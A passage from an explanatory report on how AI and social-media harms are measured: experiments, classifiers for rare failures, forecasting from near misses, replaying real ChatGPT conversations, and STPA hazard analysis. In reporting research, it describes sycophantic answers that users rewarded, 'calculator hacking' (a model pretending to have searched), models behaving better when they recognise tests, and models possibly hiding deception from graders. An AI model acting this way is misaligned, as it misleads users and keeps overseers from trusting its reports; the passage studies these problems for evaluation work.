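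Both sides can be right because they address different questions. Users were still assigned to groups at random, so the experiment is good evidence about the two feeds as they ran in those three months. It is weaker evidence about the feed Facebook ran before the emergency measures or after it lifted them. The objection weakens the reassuring result, but nobody has shown that the ordinary algorithm would have changed political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, which protected their independence, but X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them.

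### Trials of AI assistants

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large trial of ChatGPT's effects on well-being. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

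The assigned versions differed little in their effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The result that received the most attention was that heavy users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have used it more. And since every participant had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

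A trial of this size also cannot detect effects as small as Facebook's. Each of the three formats had about 327 users. Using the same conventions as the A/B test calculations above, comparing two such groups gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. An equal chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, the largest effect in the emotions experiment, would require about 39,000 people in each group.

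A larger trial by the UK's AI Security Institute and its academic partners came closer to testing a small change to a model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 3,532 participants in total, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health, and the trial did not establish that attachment had harmed anyone by then.

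Experiments also provide evidence for the problem behind the GPT-4o update, in which users may have rewarded answers that were bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested flattering and less flattering answers about personal conflicts on 1,604 people. Those who received the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers measured what people intended after a brief exposure, which may differ from what they later did. But the result shows how the more harmful version can score higher in a test that relies on ratings.

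#### Better stories that are more alike

Some effects appear only when users' results are compared with each other, however complete the record of each user is. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. Six hundred other people judged the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than those by people working alone, and less creative writers gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas also resembled each other more than the stories written without them.

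Each writer gained, and a reader of any single story would find nothing wrong. The loss exists only in the collection, so it is an emergent effect in the strict sense. An A/B test that compared average ratings would favour the AI ideas. To find the loss, somebody would have to compare the stories within each group.

Later work mostly confirms the finding. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies of generative AI and creativity, and found that people working with AI did somewhat better individually but produced a much less diverse set of ideas. But Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment in which more than 800 people saw ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from an AI. High exposure to AI ideas made the collection more diverse and did not improve individual ideas. Seeing a few AI ideas among other people's is different from asking a model for a starting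 point, so a product's effect on diversity may depend on its design.

### How an A/B test can miss harm

#### Users affect one another

An A/B test relies on the assumption that the control group is unaffected by what the other group receives. This assumption often fails on social platforms. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain in one city changed the emotional content of Facebook posts by friends in other cities where it was dry. The effects of a new feature could spread between friends in the same way, and so reach the control group.

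Suppose that 1 per cent of an app's users sleep badly because of what they watch, and the app introduces a new ranking rule. The rule selects more gripping videos, which raises this share by 0.2 percentage points among users whose feeds use it. Video makers also adapt by producing more gripping videos, which all users see, whichever rule their feeds use. This second effect adds 0.8 points when all users have the new rule, and proportionally less when only some do.

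| Situation | Users with the new rule who sleep badly | Users with the old rule who sleep badly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 1.0% | – |
| Test with half the users | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 points |
| After full release | 2.0% | – | – |

The test shows a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but the release raises the rate by 1 point. In a service with 500 million users, the company would expect to harm one million people but would harm five million. Testing on more people would not reveal the missing harm, because it affects both groups equally. The control group's rise from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent hints at this harm, but a heatwave or a popular new series could also cause it.

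The voting experiment had this problem in an extreme form. Because 98 per cent of participants received the message with faces, nearly everyone in the control group had friends who had seen it. The usual comparison between groups therefore revealed the 60,000 direct votes but not the 280,000 that came through friends. Bond and colleagues found those by comparing people whose close friends had been assigned to different groups.

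Contamination can also make a change look better than it is. If an assistant writes stronger job applications for half of its users, those users may take jobs that the other half would have gotten, and the test will show a large benefit. Once everyone has the feature, most of that benefit disappears.

A company can reduce contamination by assigning everyone in a country or group of friends to the same version. This works if people mostly influence others within the same group. But a test across 20 countries has only 20 units to compare, each with its own holidays and news, so it is much worse at detecting small effects.

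#### The test ends too early

In the trial of relationship-seeking models, people enjoyed the models at first, but over the following weeks their enjoyment declined and their attachment grew. A one-day test would have missed both changes.

Google found a similar problem with advertisements. Showing more of them on search pages brings in more money in the short run. But *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how users who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. To measure this, the researchers showed groups of users different advertisements for a long period, then showed every group the same ones and compared how often people clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. The work led Google to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

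Companies can use the same approach to look for harm, or keep a small group on the old version for months. Keeping a group on an old version is awkward for AI assistants because developers replace models so often. A group that stayed on one model for a year would miss several updates, and the comparison would show only their combined effect. The comparison would still reveal whether users were becoming worse off, which two-week tests might each miss.

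#### The average hides a minority

Suppose an update lowers the well-being of one user in 100 by 10 points on a 100-point scale and raises everyone else's by 0.2 points. The average rises by about 0.1 points, so a test that compares averages would show a slight benefit. A larger test would only make the company more certain of that benefit.

The company needs many more participants to compare subgroups than to measure an average effect. If it splits the sample into two equal halves, the estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two estimates has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between kinds of user, but their experiment was sized to detect average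 effects of about 2 degrees, so it could easily have missed such differences. Gauthier and colleagues saw signs that the X algorithm affected Republicans and independents but had little effect on Democrats, though they warned that their sample was too small to test this reliably.

Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. Li and colleagues warn that averages can conceal a harmed group and that poorly designed subgroup analysis can show harm where there is none. Naming a few groups in advance, such as teenagers or very heavy users, reduces false alarms but doesn't help if nobody knows who is vulnerable. In that case the company can count how many people became much worse off in the treatment and control groups. In the example, a sharp fall in the well-being of 1 per cent of users would show up in this count even though the average improved.

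### Whether small effects add up

Psychologists disagree about how seriously to take effects as small as these. Funder and Ozer argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that researchers too readily dismiss small correlations. They suggest that a correlation of 0.05, which is very small for a single event, can matter a great deal over many events. In baseball, for example, a batter's skill explains very little of the result of one turn at bat, but a lot of the results over a season.

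The mathematics supports this under certain conditions. If a steady trait has a correlation of r with the outcome of each event, and everything else is independent luck, its correlation with the average of k events is

√(kr² / [1 + (k − 1)r²])

If a trait's correlation with the outcome of a single event is 0.05, its correlation with the total over 400 events is about 0.71. The trait's influence on each event is no stronger, but luck averages out. This calculation assumes that the trait works in the same way every time. That is reasonable for a batter's talent, but users may well get used to an irritating feed.

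Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, in *Small Effects* (2022), argue that most true effects are small because complex behaviour usually has many causes. They argue that journals which demand large effects encourage exaggerated findings, and that small effects can have large consequences when they accumulate over time or across many people. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023), reply that researchers who claim an effect will accumulate have to support the claim with an argument others can check. If the mere possibility were enough, every effect would count as important. In practice, people may adapt to an influence, or other influences may cancel it.

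Separating accumulation across people from accumulation over time resolves much of the disagreement. The voting message is a good example of accumulation across people. Each extra vote it caused was a complete event, so the votes can be added up even if the effect ended that day. The estimate of 340,000 votes may be wrong, but it doesn't require evidence that the effect grew over time. The same would be true of deaths or hospital admissions.

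Adding up slight changes in many people is harder to justify. The hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in the experiment on emotions were real words, but it is possible that none of them involved lasting unhappiness. Kramer and colleagues suggested that their findings mattered for public health because emotions are connected to physical health, but they did not measure anyone's health, and their experiment lasted a week. Anvari and colleagues have the better case on this study.

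The effect of reordering people's feeds on X must level off over time. If hostile posts lowered people's warmth towards the other party by 2.5 degrees every week, the total after a year would be 130 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The level it reaches depends on how much of the loss carries over from one week to the next. If none does, the loss stays at 2.5 degrees however long people use the feed. If half does, it approaches 5 degrees, and if nine-tenths does, 25 degrees.

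The anger and sadness in that experiment seem to have faded quickly, as Anvari and colleagues would expect. The opinions in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues seem to have lasted, and the accounts people followed provide a mechanism that other researchers can check. So it isn't safe to assume either that effects fade or that they accumulate, even on the same platform. Piccardi and colleagues could have narrowed the range of 2.5 to 25 degrees by asking participants the same question again a few weeks after their feeds returned to normal.

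## Observation: measuring and forecasting rare failures in AI assistants

An experiment can show how a change affects the people who take part, but developers have to search real conversations to find out how often an assistant goes wrong in ordinary use. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have tried to count the harmful ones, and OpenAI has also tried to predict the count before releasing a model.

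### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million weekly users. With 800 million users, those rates amount to about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding these numbers together would count them more than once.

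The estimates describe the state users were in, not harm ChatGPT did to them, and many of these users would have been in crisis even if they had never used it. But the estimates show how many people an update could endanger. If an update led ChatGPT to give a harmful answer to one in 100 of the users with signs of suicidal planning, it would harm up to 12,000 people a week, or 0.0015 per cent of all users.

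The rate also depends on the unit counted, as it did for the routing fault in Claude. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01 per cent of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them.

OpenAI did not publish the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT answered badly, which would be the most informative figure about harm. It estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent, but did not say how common such answers had been before. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent of answers, or from 1 to 0.35 per cent.

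In a test on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the guidelines 91 per cent of the time and the previous one 77 per cent. OpenAI had selected conversations that were likely to make a model fail, so the 9 per cent failure rate does not show how often the updated model fails in ordinary use. Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians judged whether answers were desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

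### Conversations that could mislead users

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring how an assistant affects people. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what someone believed or did afterwards.

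A small language model first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. For false beliefs, a mild case might be Claude leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, and a severe one might be Claude confirming a delusion. To protect users' privacy, software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries for the researchers to read.

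Anthropic reported severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs.

They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to a conversation to report what happened.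 But an automated classifier produced the figures, and its false alarms would make them too high.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude, even if its advice on relationships stayed the same.

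#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values on Claude's advice, or to have adopted value judgements that were not their own. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

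This supports OpenAI's explanation that the GPT-4o update became sycophantic partly because users may have rewarded answers that were bad for them. The evidence is indirect, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model's scores to select one. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training with that preference model would probably not have made the problem worse on these prompts, but it would not have corrected it either.

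Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, but users may also have become more open about their troubles, or different users may have started to leave ratings. Even an improvement in the model could raise the share. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the number of complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

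### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Counting rare events is difficult even with a very accurate classifier. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer, and a classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity flags 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| In a million conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
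| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1 per cent, are correct. A company that simply counted flags would conclude that 1 conversation in 100 was dangerous, which is a hundred times the true rate.

In principle, the company can correct for the false alarms. If p is the true share of dangerous conversations and f is the share flagged, then

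f = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

p = (f − 0.01) / 0.98

But the correction requires a very precise figure for specificity. If the detector is really 98.99 per cent specific, it raises about 100 more false alarms per million conversations, and the formula gives 2 dangerous conversations in 10,000 instead of 1. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about a million harmless conversations.

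Checking a sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 2,000 of them and find 20 dangerous conversations, the company can estimate that about 100 of the 10,098 flags are right. This corrects the estimate for false alarms, but not for dangerous conversations that the detector missed.

OpenAI compared its estimates to tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are highly accurate. It accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people in distress, and it warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

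The same problem affects Anthropic's figure of 1 in 1,300. In a check against human labels, over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as correct. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential for false beliefs. If the classifier rated one in ten of these as severe, the mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it rated as severe. On the other hand, the screening step missed just over a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a related warning sign. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

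### Risk factors in the assistant's answers

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to monitor assistants without judging the user's state of mind. Its detectors read only the assistant's answers and look for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm. In four of them, the assistant claims to be conscious or to have emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the assistant's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user no matter what, or helps the user spy on someone.

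One such answer may be harmless, so the researchers want developers to count them over many conversations. To keep the cost down, a simple classifier screens every answer and a language model checks only the ones it flags. A second check can remove most of the false flags. In the million-conversation example, an equally accurate second detector would confirm 98 of the 99 correct flags but only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. The gain is smaller if they misclassify the same conversations.

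Averaged over the eight behaviours, the two-stage detector found 76 per cent of the cases in answers labelled by a person, and 86 per cent of its flags were correct. The researchers took these answers from artificial conversations designed to provoke the behaviours, and chose them partly to include enough examples of each. The behaviours are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong there.

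Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detectors on 10,066 answers from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They report that the two-stage detector flagged 1.5 per cent of the answers and the language model alone flagged 0.4 per cent. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because the two-stage detector should flag an answer only if the language model also does. Fiction also made the flags harder to interpret. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7 per cent of answers for claiming to have a body, but about three-quarters of those answers contained stage directions typical of role-play.

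The risk factors tended to cluster. In a collection of 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots, an answer was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show a behaviour if the previous answer had shown it, depending on the behaviour. One such answer may encourage the next, but the same pattern would appear if some conversations were full of these answers throughout and others had none. Akpinar and colleagues do not claim that clusters predict harm. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow the users for months, which would also help with what Li and colleagues call trajectory neglect.

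### Forecasting from near misses

All these counts require past conversations. Before release, developers have only their tests, and under the rule of three, a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues get more information from such a test by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a failure.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. One prompt might produce a dangerous answer once in ten million attempts and another once in 1,000. If a developer tried each once, both would probably look safe, although one is 10,000 times as risky as the other. The risk also adds up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

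The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt will be by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is higher for riskier prompts. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, for which

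S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

The constants μ and β set the position and spread of the scores. For high scores ε is very small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β

This is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. If Q is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then ln(1/n) = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

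The paper prints ln n − b in the last formula. This must be a slip, because it does not follow from the line before.

In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least one in 10,000. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through these two points has a slope a of about −5.68 and a constant b of about −19.5. For n = 100,000, the formula gives a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60. A company could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, even if the test produced none. With the printed sign, the formula would give over 99 per cent for n = 100,000 and almost 99 per cent for n = 100, where the measured probability was one in a million.

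#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for several kinds of dangerous information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

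This was still better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which missed by a factor of about 250 on average. The bell curve also underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The method was better at forecasting how common risky prompts would be, with forecasts off by a factor of six or seven on average. In a separate test, the researchers forecast how likely a model was to choose an undesirable action in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about 15 per cent. But forecasts using the bell curve were also fairly accurate in that test, with an error of about 30 per cent, so the questions may have been easier to forecast.

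A developer could use forecasts this rough to decide which dangers to investigate first, but hardly to certify that a model is safe. The forecasts depend on ten prompts, which may be unusual by chance. The experiments also increased the scale by at most a thousandfold, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a service with a billion conversations a day increases it a millionfold. And the method assumes that users will write the same kinds of prompts as the testers, although people who want to misuse a model change their prompts when the first ones fail.

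### Replaying real conversations

Developers can use what users have already written instead of guessing what they will write. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, the company had started to do this before releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

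The researchers randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest. For example, if someone had asked three questions about a rash, the researchers might keep the first two questions and their answers, plus the third question. The new model then writes the next answer.

An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. For each known kind, a language model grader counts the cases, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

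One advantage is that models seldom recognise the replays as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replays.

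#### Directions and rates

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deception about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the last of the four models, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release. They did this before looking at the results, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit.

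They first tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92 per cent), and the older tests did so in 7 of 13 (54 per cent).

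This comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. In three of the six cases that the older tests got wrong, neither model had failed on any prompt, and the researchers counted the tie as a mistake. Developers also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

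Predicting the rate itself is harder. The simplest forecast is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, the model before it. The simulation was closer to the truth than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The table gives four examples, in cases per 100,000 answers.

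| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

When most rates stay about the same, few forecasts are more accurate than assuming no change, but that assumption can never predict that an update will make failures more common. The simulation predicted the rise in hateful content, though it underestimated the size of the rise. It did not predict the rise in emotional reliance, which became about two and a half times as common.

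The forecasts for harassment and self-harm also show why the simulation can be better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself. The researchers predicted the direction by comparing the simulated rates of both models, so a bias that affected both largely cancelled out. For self-harm, the forecast of 5.5 was higher than GPT-5.2's actual rate but lower than its simulated rate of 6.2, so the researchers correctly predicted a fall. For harassment, the simulated rate fell slightly but the actual rate rose, so the predicted direction was wrong.

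#### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behavior that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as if it had searched for information. Users may believe that the answer is based on a source the model never consulted. The researchers class this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

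The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that this is a single case, discovered in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the researchers checked about 700,000 real answers, which would have contained about 12 cases at the predicted rate and nearly 250 at the actual rate. A company whose service gives a billion answers a day would expect 17,000 cases a day and get 352,000. The same error in a forecast of dangerous medical advice would have much worse consequences.

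To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 answer again. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the replay. They also compared these replays with replays of the older GPT-5.2 conversations used for the forecasts, to measure how much error came from using older conversations. Most of the large errors came from the replay. If the replay had matched real use perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

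The researchers suspect the main problem was that software generated the replayed answers differently from the real product, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem. A model may use a browser differently if the browser responds differently, and an assistant that can edit files or send messages could do real damage if a replay connected it to live systems.

OpenAI has therefore experimented with using a second language model to simulate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, giving the second model the original session, a copy of the code, a record of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then judged which of two endings to a session was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it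 had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. This makes better forecasts plausible for assistants that use tools, but the researchers have not yet shown that simulating the tools would have prevented the error about calculator hacking.

#### What the replays leave out

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. Some people probably choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and others attach a medical report or a contract to ask for advice. An update that harmed mainly these users could go unnoticed.

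The new model also writes only the last answer in each replay, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so the replay cannot show how the new model's answers would affect what the user says next. For example, a flattered user might ask bolder questions. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That suggests the limit matters little for the categories they tracked, most of which a grader can recognise in a single answer, but it does not show that a simulation could predict how months of use would affect someone.

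A random sample can easily miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real answers. On their assumptions, including that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds that occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 answers. In a service that gives a billion answers a day, a new kind just below that threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

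People outside OpenAI can't repeat the analysis on its private data, but they can use public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. An outside auditor could learn something from public conversations, although WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and may not reflect how people use assistants now.

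Finally, the results depend on the graders, which are GPT-5 models. To detect some kinds of deception, they rely on the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and future models may write down less reasoning or learn to keep signs of deception out of it. Comparing the forecast with real use cannot reveal the cases that the graders miss, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate used to check it. If they miss half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. To detect the missed cases, people would have to read a sample of the answers that the graders had passed.

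## System-theoretic hazard analysis, step by step

Unlike tests and replays, which need an existing model, a hazard analysis can start when a change is only a proposal, because analysts work from a diagram of who controls what. Nancy Leveson's method for this, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), is based on STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes), her set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Analysts use STPA to look for losses that a system could cause in future, and CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory), which shares those assumptions, to explain a loss that has already happened.

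### Safety as a control problem

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) points out that the usual way of explaining an outage, as a chain of events, depends on an arbitrary choice of first event. Suppose a programmer introduces a bug, the bug overloads some servers, and the servers crash. The outage could have begun when the servers crashed, when the programmer introduced the bug, or when the company first automated the task. The obvious remedies, fixing the bug or adding servers, break this chain but leave in place whatever allowed it to form, so a similar one can form elsewhere.

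STAMP builds on Leveson's argument that accidents happen when nobody enforces the limits that keep a system safe. Broken parts count as causes, but so do harmful interactions between working parts, unsuitable algorithms and outside disturbances. STAMP uses "control" broadly. A program controls a server by setting its limits, a manager controls an engineer by setting priorities, and a regulator controls a company by making rules.

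A controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system, and a way to observe its state. Leveson adapted these four requirements from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A thermostat's goal is a set temperature. It acts by switching the heating on and off, its model is that heating warms the room, and it observes the room through a thermometer. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermometer, the heating stays off and the room gets cold, even though every part works.

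Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of missing observation, which Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz contributed. Her university had a flight simulator with the same pedals as the real aircraft, but the simulator's pedals kept breaking. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was to change the software so that pilots got the missing feedback, though stronger pedals or better-trained pilots might also have reduced the damage.

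STAMP also gives engineers more time to find and correct a hazard, because it treats a hazard as a state that a system can be in for weeks before anything is lost. For example, software may contain a bug that no input has triggered yet, or an alarm may go off where nobody receives it. CrowdStrike's software was in such a state for months before its outage. In a chain-of-events model, the system seems normal until the last event, when there is hardly any time to react.

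### The four steps, applied to Google's quota rightsizer

Google sets quotas for the computing resources that some of its internal software may use. A program called the quota rightsizer compares each service's quota with its actual use, and lowers the quota if the service consistently uses less, to free resources for others. In 2021 the rightsizer cut the quota of a critical service far below what it was using, which led to a significant outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss use this case to explain STPA.

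#### Losses and hazards

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an outage, and the hazard is that a service has fewer resources than it needs. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out individual components. An entry such as "the usage monitor fails" would narrow the search to one cause too early. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because the hazard should state what unsafe means. Analysts can then restate each hazard as a constraint on the whole system. In this example, every service must have the resources it needs.

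#### The control structure

Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the things they control. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. The rightsizer sends new quotas down to the quota system, which sends figures on current use back up. The people who could stop a mistaken cut are above the rightsizer. The table describes both controllers in terms of the four conditions.

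| Controller | Goal | Action | Model | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightsizer | Keep quotas close to actual use | Lower a quota | Its latest figure for the service's use | Usage figures from the quota system |
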